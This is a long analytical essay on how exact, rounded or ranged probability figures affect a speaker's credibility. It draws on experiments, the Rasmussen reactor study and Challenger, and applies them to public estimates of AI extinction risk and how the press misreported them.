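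Readers can also take round numbers too literally. Welsh and colleagues reanalyzed an older study in which 123 petroleum professionals gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure contained the right answer. Only 42 percent of the ranges did, so the professionals looked badly overconfident. The researchers then assumed that round endpoints were approximate, which turns a range of 100 to 500 into one of 50 to 550. On that reading, 51 percent of the ranges contained the right answer. Widening the ranges was almost certain to raise that share, as Welsh and colleagues admit, but the size of the change suggests that taking people's round numbers literally can make them seem more overconfident than they are. Someone who treats Hubinger's 10 percent as an exact minimum is also taking a round number too literally.

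### Competent, but a bit uptight

People also judge a speaker's personality from the numbers they use, and some of these judgments are unflattering. *Context, precision, and social perception* (Beltrama, Solt and Burnett, 2022) compared reactions to someone who says "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "about fifty minutes". In the larger of its two experiments, 810 people each saw one short cartoon conversation in which a character answered a question in one of these ways. They rated the character on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into three scores.

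| What the character said | Intelligent, articulate, confident, trustworthy | Friendly, cool, laid-back, likable | Pedantic, uptight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forty-nine" | 5.16 | 4.15 | 3.85 |
| "Fifty" | 5.06 | 4.60 | 3.59 |
| "About fifty" | 4.90 | 4.84 | 3.49 |

The exact figure made the character seem more competent than "about fifty" did, but considerably less likable. Compared with plain "fifty", it made the character seem less likable and more pedantic, and the 0.10-point gain in competence could easily be chance. The smaller experiment, with 155 people, also found no clear difference in competence between the exact and plain round figures.

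That second comparison suggests that a speaker who says "20 percent" instead of "16 percent" would seem nearly as competent, and warmer. The word "about" seems to reduce perceived competence more than rounding does. Another possible explanation, from Beltrama and colleagues, is that listeners sometimes take a plain round number as exact. A journey can take exactly fifty minutes, so a speaker who says "fifty" may seem precise without sounding fussy.

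The setting changed some of these reactions. In the smaller experiment, a witness in court seemed more competent when giving an exact number than an approximate one (5.13 versus 4.74), but the scores were almost identical among colleagues getting to know each other. In the larger experiment, a character trying to persuade a town council member seemed more competent using an exact number than a plain round one (5.23 versus 4.98). A witness in court seemed no less friendly when saying "forty-nine" than "fifty".

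Participants in both experiments disliked speakers who gave exact numbers. The effects of setting are less well established. Those that appeared in one experiment mostly failed to appear in the other, so I wouldn't conclude from them that an exact extinction probability belongs in testimony to a legislature and not in small talk.

### From prices to probabilities

Almost everything in these experiments was a quantity that somebody could know. Beltrama and colleagues deliberately chose examples where the speaker could plausibly have the exact figure. The NBA keeps records of shooting percentages, and anyone can look up a distance or the price of a DVD drive. Because these figures can be checked, listeners can reasonably think "they wouldn't say 49 unless they'd checked". Nobody can check the probability of human extinction, so a listener who understands this has no reason to think that a speaker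 who gives an exact figure has checked it.

Some researchers expect the effect to reverse in such cases. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take an exact forecast as a sign of expertise unless the exactness seems unwarranted. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes the principle that an estimate should be only as precise as the uncertainty allows, which implies that someone who gives a single figure for something incalculable will lose credibility. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) reported in *The too-much precision effect* that even with prices, experts can react badly to very exact offers.

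Most people who hear an extinction probability, however, aren't experts. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When Forming First Offers, Take Precision into Account* notes that almost all of 49 studies showing the power of exact offers used amateur negotiators, who knew little about the right price. Members of the public reading about AI risk are in much the same position, so Gold's worry about implied expertise is plausible. But Gold was objecting to a round "10%", and experiments comparing $29.75 with $30 can't show whether a round number makes someone seem more expert than no number at all.

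Risk messages would be a closer comparison than prices, but *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* finds surprisingly little evidence on whether exact or round numbers work better in messages about health risks. It describes two plausible theories with opposite predictions. Exact numbers may make the source seem more confident, but round numbers are easier to process, which tends to make people like them more.

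The basketball experiments suggest that extra decimal places may have little effect. The hundredths in Robins's 17.42 percent don't help a person decide whether to worry about AI, just as tenths of a point didn't help anyone guess the score of the player in 108th place. If people treat extinction figures the same way, many readers will ignore the decimals.

The effect of exact numbers is harder to predict when the forecasts come from AI models. Participants in the 2013 study read nothing into a computer's extra digits, which suggests that AIRO's 12.3 percent would impress people no more than 12 percent. But that computer only averaged prices, whereas AIRO's models also explain their answers, so people may read more into their extra digits, as they did with the retailer's.

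## Evidence that exact numbers signal overreach

Almost all the research on exact offers had used amateurs, so Loschelder and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs to test whether exact prices also work on people who negotiate for a living.

### Where extra digits stop helping

In the first experiment, estate agents and people from other occupations read a detailed listing for a house and stated the most they would pay for it. The listings differed only in the asking price. The roundest was €980,000, and the most exact were €978,781.63 and €981,218.37.

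The amateurs would pay about €30,000 more for each extra digit. The agents' limit rose at first and then fell. The curve that best fitted their answers, in thousands of euros, was

481 + 101.3*d* − 10.55*d*²

where *d* is the number of digits before the price trails off into zeros. The curve gives €641,000 when *d* is two, €724,000 when it is five (as in €978,790) and €616,000 when it is eight. So the agents didn't object to exactness as such. Extra digits helped the seller up to about the fifth, and by the eighth the benefit had gone.

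Jewellers and goldsmiths reacted the same way to the price of a diamond necklace. The cents may have looked silly on such expensive things, so in the third experiment estate agents bid for a chemical plant priced without them. In the last two experiments, some sellers gave a reason for their exact price. The table shows the most that people would pay, on average.

| Buyers | Round price | More exact | Most exact | Most exact, with a reason |
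|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents, chemical plant | €19.64m | €21.95m | €19.85m | – |
| Car salespeople, used Peugeot | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Car mechanics, same Peugeot | €21,875 | €23,285 | €23,586 | €24,222 |
| Recruiters, starting salary | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

The agents would pay €2.3 million more for the plant when the seller asked for €25,750,000 than when the seller asked for €26,000,000. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when the seller asked for €25,748,637. In two of the three expert groups, the most exact price did about as well as the round one. It seemed to do worse than the round price only among the car salespeople, and that difference could be due to chance.

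The mechanics had worked with cars for about as long as the salespeople but typically sold one a year, compared with the salespeople's 125. They still responded to extra digits as other amateurs did, which suggests that bargaining experience made the difference.

### What the experts held against the seller

If exact numbers worked only by making people think in smaller steps, they should have kept working on experts. Loschelder and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate the seller's competence from 1 to 7, for instance on whether the seller knew what the property was worth. These ratings statistically accounted for the steady rise among amateurs and the rise and fall among experts. The exactness of participants' own counteroffers, which the researchers took as a sign of thinking in small steps, did not account for either pattern.

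The experts had presumably learned that competent sellers don't open with prices as exact as €978,781.63, but an explanation could improve their opinion of someone who made an exact offer. When one car seller explained that the price was an expert's appraisal, corrected for dealers' inspections, a small scratch on the mudguard and long-distance use, the average competence rating for the most exact price rose from 3.25 to 4.07. The rating for a job candidate rose from 2.87 to 3.82 when the candidate described adjusting an average salary for grades, qualifications and internships.

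The car seller's explanation might have worked partly because it contained good news about the car. The salary experiment is a better test because candidates gave the reason at every level of exactness. Giving the reason added about €700 to what recruiters would pay after a round request and €1,300 after the most exact one. That fits the theory, but chance alone would produce a similar overall pattern about 8 times in 100.

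Neither explanation contained any arithmetic, so nobody could check that a scratched mudguard led to €27,837.63. Loschelder and colleagues leave open whether an empty explanation would work just as well. If it would, a speaker could give arbitrary digits without losing credibility, merely by sounding methodical.

Frech, Loschelder and Friese (2019) repeated the test with 400 estate agents in a preregistered study, *How and why different forms of expertise moderate anchor precision*. Some agents negotiated over a house and others over a motor yacht, which is outside their trade. Too much precision backfired in both cases, and the seller's perceived competence again explained it. So general negotiating experience seems to be enough for too much precision to backfire, even without knowing what the object should cost. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original experiments, so this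 wasn't an independent replication.

### A 2 percent risk with decimals

Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, tested health risk estimates, which are much more like extinction probabilities than prices are. They had noticed that one real website gave an imaginary 55-year-old woman a 2.1 percent chance of breast cancer within ten years, while another gave her a 5.05399 percent chance. At least one estimate must be badly wrong, and the five decimal places don't help identify which.

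In one study, 3,422 American adults imagined using an online calculator for their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. They answered questions about themselves, but each saw a randomly assigned risk of about 2 percent, with up to three decimal places, such as 1.9 or 2.133 percent.

| Decimals | Rated it highly believable | Average believability (1 to 6) | How large it felt (0 to 1) | Recalled it exactly |
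|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 4.35 | 0.21 | 93% |
| One | 45% | 4.24 | 0.24 | 83% |
| Two | 45% | 4.21 | 0.23 | 70% |
| Three | 42% | 4.19 | 0.26 | 43% |

When the figure was a whole number, 7 to 10 more people in every hundred called it highly believable than when it included decimals. Decimals also made the risk feel slightly larger, whether the figure was just above or just below 2 percent.

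These effects are tiny. The number of decimals explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in believability and 0.4 percent of the variation in how large the risk felt. When participants later compared two estimates with different numbers of decimals, 80 percent found them equally believable, 11 percent found the one with fewer decimals more believable, and 9 percent the one with more. With thousands of participants, even a difference this small is unlikely to be due to chance, but a speaker addressing fifty people would hardly notice it.

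It also isn't clear that people saw the decimals as overreach. Decimals didn't make the first estimate seem less accurate or more likely to be wrong. In the side-by-side comparison, 20 percent said the figure with more decimals was more scientific, and 11 percent said the other was. Witteman and colleagues suspect that whole numbers are more believable because they are easier to understand. A listener may therefore find 16.4 percent more scientific than 16 percent but be slightly less inclined to believe it.

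### When the same digits help or hurt

These results are compatible with the precision effect. Someone who has never sold a house may take an asking price of €978,781.63 as a sign of careful research, while an estate agent who has seen hundreds of asking prices knows that such an exact one is strange.

Whether an exact number seems strange depends on the context. Loschelder and colleagues doubt that stock traders would penalise an exact offer, because they see exact prices all day. People also expect a website to show unrounded results, which may be partly why Witteman's participants barely reacted to three decimal places. Neither expectation applies to a person who announces a probability for something unprecedented, so that person has to justify the digits.

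The experiments also measured different things. Witteman and colleagues asked whether people believed a number, while the price experiments measured how far it shifted people's own estimates toward it. A listener could call 16.4 percent ridiculous and still give an estimate closer to it than they would have otherwise.

### The reactor study

In the 1970s, experts criticized a famous estimate of nuclear risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as the Rasmussen report after the engineer who directed it, estimated how often American nuclear power plants would have serious accidents. No commercial plant of the type it covered had melted its fuel, so the team couldn't calculate a rate from past cases. Instead, they drew event trees, which trace what could follow an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to the broken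 pumps or human mistakes that could cause it. Many of the numbers came from records of how often pumps and valves failed.

The team concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The summary that most people read put the yearly chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at any of 100 plants at one in a million, the same as for a meteorite. It put a person's yearly chance of dying at one in 4,000 from cars and one in 5 billion from reactors. According to notes under the charts, the accident probabilities could be five times higher or lower, but the table with the one in 5 billion figure had no range.

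Congressman Morris Udall asked for a review because he thought people were using the study as a near guarantee of safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a core meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study team had struggled to allow for a single event, such as a fire, disabling several safety systems at once. The reviewers also said that the summary described the study poorly.

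In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. A policy statement its chairman sent to Congress still supported the method (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also told its staff to send out the study only with the review attached, much as Kent's office had printed warnings across its tables.

Harold Lewis, who led the review, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the study had overstated its precision, but that this didn't make nuclear power less safe than people had thought. But the presenter had opened the programme by saying some of the government's reassurance was unfounded. Henry Kendall, a physicist who had long criticised the industry, said the claim that reactors were proven safe had been "essentially demolished", though he admitted they might not be unsafe. *Comparison of the EPRI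 and Lewis Committee Review*, a response from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic.

The study lost its authority before anybody had shown that its main number was wrong. In his short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock calls this a "public humiliation" that seemed to make the work irrelevant.

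Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core. The study's estimate implied that one core would melt about every 278 years among the 72 reactors then in the country, or every 56 years at the highest rate in its stated range. One accident couldn't disprove those figures, but it hardly supported them. Yet Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that the accident restored the study's credibility. The team had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident. Engineers could trust the study's account of how reactors fail without trusting its estimate of how often they fail.

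The study had other problems besides overstated precision. The agency that commissioned it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and had wanted to show that reactors were safe. A sentence about a scratched mudguard satisfied car salespeople, but physicists wanted to check the calculations, which the reviewers found almost impossible to follow even though they had been published.

### The shuttle that could fly daily for 300 years

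NASA's estimate for the space shuttle was a plainer mistake. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

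A safety officer had based an estimate on the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Excluding the early failures of new designs gave perhaps 1 in 50, and special care might bring that below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

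Testing the managers' number would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, by the same arithmetic that requires 300 uneventful forecasts to test a floor of 1 percent. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22 percent if the engineers were right and 0.025 percent if the managers were right, so the accident was nearly 900 times as likely on the engineers' estimate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

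NASA's managers deserved to lose credibility because their number was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, and adding "roughly" would not have fixed that. The Rasmussen team lost credibility because it overstated how certain it was of its number. Both figures were already round, so removing digits would not have helped either group.

Feynman's own estimate was "of the order of a percent (it is difficult to be more accurate)". He meant "more precise", since his estimate turned out to be quite accurate.

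### What to expect from 10, 16 and 16.4 percent

No experiment here tested extinction probabilities, so any prediction about them is an inference from prices, cancer risks and two engineering disputes.

A speaker who says 10 percent probably won't lose credibility for being too exact, because people often use 10 for guesses. But the figure can still seem too confident if nothing indicates how uncertain it is. The Rasmussen report suggests that experts will object to this apparent overconfidence even when they can't say whether the number is too high or too low.

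Most of the public would probably react to 16 percent much as they would to 10 percent, apart from the slightly higher risk. Some may assume that the speaker calculated it and give it a little more weight. Both are whole numbers, so the kidney cancer results give no reason to expect people to find 16 percent less believable. People who work with forecasts could react either way. In the price experiments, moderately exact figures impressed experts most, but those experts had good reason to think that someone could value a house fairly closely. Extinction estimates should start to look foolish at a much lower level of precision. Even superforecasters could distinguish only about 11 levels of probability on much shorter-range questions, so 16 percent may already be too precise.

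I expect such people to react worst to 16.4 percent. If estate agents' reaction to the yacht is any guide, they could dislike the figure without knowing anything about AI. The public would probably mind much less. If the kidney cancer results carry over, giving the risk as 16.4 percent instead of 16 percent would reduce the number of people who find it highly believable by about 7 in a hundred, make the risk feel very slightly larger, and lead more people to forget the exact figure.

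Giving reasons should help a speaker defend the 16 in 16.4% more than the .4. A sceptical expert may respect a speaker who explains, as Carlsmith did, which steps lead to catastrophe and how likely each one seems. But if the inputs are round guesses, the only honest explanation for the decimal is that multiplying them produced it. That might reassure an amateur, but an expert would probably ask why the speaker didn't round the answer.

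## Whether rounding, ranges and stated confidence protect credibility

A speaker who can't defend the last digit of 16.4 percent can round the figure, give a range such as 5 to 30 percent, or state their best guess and say separately how much they trust it. People who recommend these forms accept that an extinction probability is a guess, and they hope listeners will think better of it if it is presented as one.

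### A round number is easy to misread

Rounding only helps if the listener notices it. A forecaster who says "10 percent" often means "about a tenth" and would rather not be held to the figure. But a factory manager who tests a thousand light bulbs and finds a hundred duds will also say "10 percent". Gold worries that the public takes Hubinger's figure for an expert's estimate based on evidence, which would make it more like the factory manager's figure.

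Adding "roughly" does less than speakers might hope. Gregory Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, points out that "roughly 1,000" might mean that the last three digits are uncertain or that the first one is. (This is not the Harold Lewis who led the reactor review.)

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quoted Hubinger's figure correctly, then joked that it was slightly less than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The joke puts the two numbers on the same scale, but playoff odds draw on past seasons, a known schedule and bookmakers who lose money when they are wrong, while Hubinger's number has no similar basis.

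### How Hubinger's figure changed in the retelling

In the post, Hubinger wrote "I personally think" before the figure and then gave a reason for it, that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI.

Several outlets reported the number carefully. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) both include "more than" in their headlines. The Slashdot item quotes a BBC report that also kept the ten-year deadline. Slashdot's editor filed the item as coming "from the shared-personal-beliefs dept.", which is a fair description of a subjective probability.

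Other reports changed some of the details. Maxwell gave a flat 10 percent in both the headline and the opening sentence, although the article later quotes the whole post. Briefly's *Shut It Down* kept the figure but called Hubinger a former employee. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, left out the probability and attached Hubinger's deadline to Coxon's warning. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, got the probability, the date and the speaker wrong in the headline but reported all three correctly in the article.

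| Version | Probability | Deadline | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Within the next decade | Hubinger's |
| CBS News, headline | More than 10% | – | An Anthropic researcher's |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | More than 10% | Next 10 years | An Anthropic safety researcher's |
| Briefly, headline | More than 10% | – | A former Anthropic employee's |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | Within 10 years | An Anthropic researcher's |
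| Leong, headline | – | By 2036 | The researcher who quit |
| Chen, headline | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon's |

The wrong date probably came from confusing two similar phrases. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Coxon's "by the end of the decade" and, a few lines later, Hubinger's "within the next decade". Someone summarising the story quickly could easily take these for the same deadline, but Coxon meant about 2030 and Hubinger meant 2036.

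If the risk were the same every year, wrongly dating a 10 percent chance over ten years to the end of 2030 would more than double the implied danger. A 10 percent chance over ten years would mean about 4.4 percent by the end of 2030, while a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over ten years. The exaggeration is probably larger, because Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and would presumably put most of the danger in the later years.

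If Hubinger were a former employee, the number would be the same, but people might judge it differently. A reader who suspects Anthropic's staff of hyping a company that is about to sell shares has less reason to suspect someone who has left.

Hubinger's figure was already round, but that didn't prevent these errors, because journalists mostly dropped or replaced the words around the number. Speakers can avoid some of the errors by saying "by September 2036" instead of "within the next decade", which can be mistaken for "by the end of this decade". It's harder to stop people from dropping "more than".

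### Lewis's objection to rounding

Lewis dislikes rounding even when everyone understands it, because it discards information. Lewis does accept cutting digits that only look like evidence. If one patient in seven recovers on a new treatment, a doctor shouldn't report 14.285 percent without explanation. But if your best guess is that the United Nations has a 12 percent chance of declaring a famine in South Sudan this year, Lewis would say 12 percent, even though 10 percent sounds more modest and someone may mock you for claiming to see the future.

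There are 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 but only 11 multiples of ten. It takes about 6.7 yes-or-no questions to pick out one of 101 values and about 3.5 to pick out one of 11, which is roughly what Lewis means by saying that rounding to tens loses half the information. Rounding errors can also grow when the figures are used in a longer calculation. Using 10 instead of 12 makes a figure a sixth too low, and in a product of six guesses like Carlsmith's, six such errors in the same direction would shrink the answer to about a third of what it should be.

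Lewis argues that most people's extra digits may carry information that studies have had too little data to detect. Someone torn between 10 and 15 percent but leaning towards 10 might say 12, and rounding would remove any sign of that lean. Events forecast at 43 percent may happen slightly more often than events forecast at 42 percent, even if nobody ever collects enough forecasts to prove it.

That seems right for famines and elections, where forecasters as a group do better than chance. Nobody knows whether they do so on extinction, so nobody knows whether the lean from 15 towards 10 is in the right direction. Rounding can also help people whose errors all run in one direction. Many of the ordinary forecasters' very low estimates in Friedman and colleagues' study were probably too close to zero, which may be why rounding slightly improved them on the median question.

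Another reply is that a two-point gap is too small to matter. Lewis says that if a decision about famine relief depends on whether the risk is 10 or 12 percent, the decision-maker should try to improve the estimate. If there isn't time, they should use 12 percent, because it is at least slightly more likely to lead to the right choice.

### Resilience

Lewis wants speakers to keep the 12 percent and add a statement of its resilience, meaning how little they would expect more evidence to change it. Someone might give a 50 percent chance that a coin will land heads and a 50 percent chance that it's before noon in a town they have never heard of. A few seconds of searching online would move the noon estimate to nearly 0 or nearly 100 percent, while almost nothing they could look up would change the coin estimate, so only the coin estimate is resilient.

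Lewis suggests stating how far more work would probably move the estimate, as in "12 percent, but another five hours on this would move me by about 6 points". A speaker can also guess what better forecasters would say, as in "12 percent, but I'm 95 percent sure that the median superforecaster would be somewhere between 0 and 45". Both suit extinction estimates unusually well because people can check them before the outcome is known, by putting in the five hours or asking some superforecasters. Carlsmith's estimate went from about 5 percent to more than 10 in roughly a year, so "I could easily double this within a year" would have been a good statement of resilience in 2021.

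The wording needs some care. As in the power-grid example, a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 10 percent who thinks they are equally likely to end up at 4 or 16 is being consistent. Someone who expects to go "up or down by a factor of two" will end up at 5 or 20, and if those are equally likely the average is 12.5. To justify 10 percent today, they have to think halving is twice as likely as doubling:

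⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 20% = 10%

Lewis admits that giving a precise figure and saying how much further thought might change it is sometimes not worth the effort. Someone going into town, for example, shouldn't tell a friend that they'll be back in 13 minutes but would expect to revise that by three minutes after an hour's thought. Extinction is surely important enough to justify the extra words. But if journalists drop "more than", they will probably also drop a clause about five more hours of thinking, leaving the public with a bare 12 percent that looks more calculated than 10 would have.

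### What ranges do for a forecaster

A range is harder to separate from its uncertainty, because the uncertainty is part of the figure.

*The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) provides the most encouraging evidence for ranges. In three studies, people read mock intelligence forecasts that combined a written account of the evidence with either a single probability or a range. Looking back on a forecast, participants tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had been a range.

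That benefit is hard to extend to extinction forecasts. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to assign blame. If it doesn't, people may blame the speaker for frightening them, and it is unknown whether giving a range would reduce that blame. Participants in one of the studies also found ranges more useful for making decisions when the probability was higher and single figures more useful when it was lower, and most extinction estimates are low.

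The written account also seemed to influence people less when it came with a range. Someone warning about extinction usually tells a story about how it might happen, so adding a range could make the story less persuasive, which a speaker worried about exaggerating might welcome.

Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues found a less welcome reaction in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*. In five of their six experiments, 923 students and online workers compared forecasts from two imaginary teams of climate scientists. One team might predict that temperatures would rise by between 1.1 and 6.4°C, and the other by between 2.2 and 5.4°C. The wider range contains the narrower one, so it is right whenever the narrower one is, but it gives less information about what will happen.

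Some participants were asked which forecast conveyed more certainty or uncertainty, and they mostly took the wide range to be the uncertain one. Others were asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct. The wide range is the only logical answer to that question, but only about 40 percent picked it, and a quarter picked the narrow one. Across the experiments that offered a third answer, 45 percent of participants treated the narrow range as more certain and 26 percent the wide one.

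They also tended to credit the scientists who gave narrow ranges with more expertise. On a scale from 1 (the wide-range team definitely had more expertise) to 5 (the narrow-range team definitely did), the average was 3.50 when the experimenters had asked which forecast conveyed more certainty or uncertainty, and 3.29 when they had asked which was more certain or uncertain to be correct. Both averages are a little above the neutral 3.

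In the last experiment, 105 students in Oslo read explanations of both ways of thinking about ranges and rated how natural and logical each seemed. They preferred the idea that a wide range means uncertainty, but by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. So people can see the case for a wide range once someone explains it, but Løhre and colleagues suspect that most don't think of it themselves.

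These results don't contradict Dieckmann's. Løhre's participants judged forecasts without an outcome to compare them against, while Dieckmann and colleagues found a gain in credibility when people judged forecasts afterwards. A forecaster who gives a range might therefore seem less expert at first but less foolish once the outcome is known. The first impression matters more for extinction forecasts, because the speaker wants people to act before anyone knows the outcome.

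A range of probabilities is also harder to interpret than a range of temperatures. If the temperature rises by 3°C, both climate teams were right. But whether or not AI kills everyone, the outcome won't show that "5 to 30 percent" contained the right answer. Listeners may reasonably ask what the 5 and the 30 are limits on. Using Lewis's wording, a speaker can answer that they would be surprised if a month of good research moved their estimate outside that range.

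That wording might help in another way. Løhre and colleagues cite a later experiment that attached probabilities to the ranges. Most participants said a wide range with a 90 percent chance of being right was more certain than a narrow one with a 50 percent chance. Løhre and colleagues also suggest giving two ranges at once. Someone worried about AI could say "probably 10 to 20 percent, and almost certainly between 2 and 40", though four numbers are a lot for one sentence.

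### Ignorance or chance

Whether a range sounds like ignorance may depend on where people think the uncertainty comes from. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature across the country will be between 8 and 15°C partly describes real differences between places. But a patient who is told that their blood type is A or B will expect the doctor to know which, because a test can settle it.

Løhre and colleagues tried to get people to think about climate forecasts more as they think about weather forecasts. In two experiments, they told some participants that the ranges covered temperatures "in different countries" and sea levels "in different parts of the world". This wording made no clear difference to which range people considered more certain.

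AI extinction would be a single event on a single planet, so a range can't describe variation between places. Some of the uncertainty does look like chance, such as who will be president when a dangerous system appears, or whether somebody notices a warning in time. But whether a given method can control a superintelligent machine is a fact about the machine that nobody has discovered yet, which makes it more like the blood type. I suspect most listeners who hear "5 to 30 percent" will think the speaker doesn't know. They will be right, but the range won't make the speaker seem more expert.

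A speaker can sometimes do better by saying what they don't know. Suppose someone thinks there's a one in four chance that superintelligent AI will be very hard to control. They put extinction at 40 percent if it is and 1 percent if it isn't. Their overall estimate is

¼ × 40% + ¾ × 1% = 10.75%

or about 11 percent. "Between 1 and 40 percent" would be a fair summary, but it sounds like a shrug. "40 percent if these systems turn out to be very hard to control, 1 percent if not, and I lean towards not" gives the same limits and tells listeners what evidence would change the speaker's mind.

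### Numbers and words after the event

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* describes experiments that Jenkins, Harris and Lark ran in 2017 and 2018. Participants read a forecast that an event was "unlikely", had a 20 percent chance, or had a 10 to 30 percent chance. Before they knew the outcome, they found no format clearly more credible than the others. After learning that the event had happened, they found the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been a number, and the range protected credibility as well as the single figure did. Many people would instead advise a nervous forecaster to avoid numbers, because words are easier to back away from.

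In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Robert Collins and David Mandel doubted that people simply prefer numbers. They pointed out that a word like "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like advice to ignore the possibility. "A 20 percent chance" describes about the same odds but directs attention to the event happening. Similarly, you probably won't cook for someone who tells you it's doubtful that they'll come to dinner, but you might if they tell you there's some chance.

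In the first of two experiments, 258 Canadians and Americans imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser said a large price rise was unlikely or likely, or gave it about a 20 percent or about a 70 percent chance. Participants read that they had followed the forecast in buying or not buying the shares, and that they were now much richer or poorer as a result. They rated how surprising the outcome was, how accurate the forecast had been, how much blame or credit the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

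| What the adviser predicted | What happened | More credible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A rise was improbable ("unlikely" or 20%) | The shares rose | Number |
| A rise was improbable ("unlikely" or 20%) | The shares fell | Word |
| A rise was probable ("likely" or 70%) | Either | No clear difference |

So numbers regained their advantage only when an improbable event occurred. When it didn't, the adviser who had said "unlikely" got more credit than the one who had said 20 percent. This fits the idea that people judge the advice they think they heard, since "unlikely" was clear advice not to buy, and that advice turned out to be good. The second experiment supported this idea, because words conveyed the implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly.

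An extinction probability of 10 percent is low, and people can judge it afterwards only if extinction hasn't happened. That is the case in the second row of the table, where words did better than numbers. But the word that did better was "unlikely", and people warning about AI say instead that extinction "could" happen, as Coxon did, or that it's a real possibility. Those phrases direct attention to the event, as numbers do, and may sound just as wrong in 2036 if everyone is still alive. Collins and Mandel didn't test them, so their experiments give a worried speaker no clear reason to replace 10 percent with words.

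Collins and Mandel recommend stating the forecast as a number and arguing for the advice separately. A listener who hears only "10 percent" has to guess whether the speaker wants a treaty, a halt to AI development or a larger research budget. A speaker who gives the number and then argues for the research budget can still defend that advice if humanity survives.

### Saying how sure you are

"I'm not very confident in this number" can mean several things. Jeffrey Friedman, who led the study of rounding, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the answer, and how much new information would change the estimate. The last is close to what Lewis calls resilience.

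The quality of the evidence, the agreement among experts and the prospect of learning more can vary independently. Before a medical scan, a doctor may have reliable statistics that patients with certain symptoms have a 10 percent chance of cancer, and colleagues may all agree. But tomorrow's scan will push the figure towards 0 or 100, so the doctor should wait a day before operating. A historian who puts a 10 percent chance on some theory about a lost city may have poor evidence, colleagues who disagree and no prospect of learning more, and so gains nothing by waiting.

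The evidence on AI extinction is poor, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. It is less obvious how much the estimates will change over the next few years, which matters most to a government deciding whether to wait. Delaying an expensive decision may be sensible if research is likely to show soon whether advanced AI is controllable, provided the danger doesn't arrive first, but if research won't show that, waiting only uses up time. Saying "I'm very uncertain" doesn't tell the government which situation it is in.

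Hinton's disclaimer to the BBC, which Harford quotes, has the same gap. Hinton said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, which is candid about the evidence and warns listeners not to take his 10 percent for a measurement. But he didn't say whether he would also find 1 percent or 50 percent reasonable, so Lewis would say that he told people he was uncertain without telling them how uncertain.

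Critics can also use the disclaimer against the estimate. Harford replies "Quite so" and asks what a sensible estimate would even look like, in a column that doubts whether exchanging such numbers is useful. But Harford doesn't accuse Hinton of overclaiming, and it would be hard to do so. Harford wonders whether people reacted so strongly to Hubinger's post because of its "maniacally cheery exclamation mark", which suggests that tone may do more damage than a missing margin of error.

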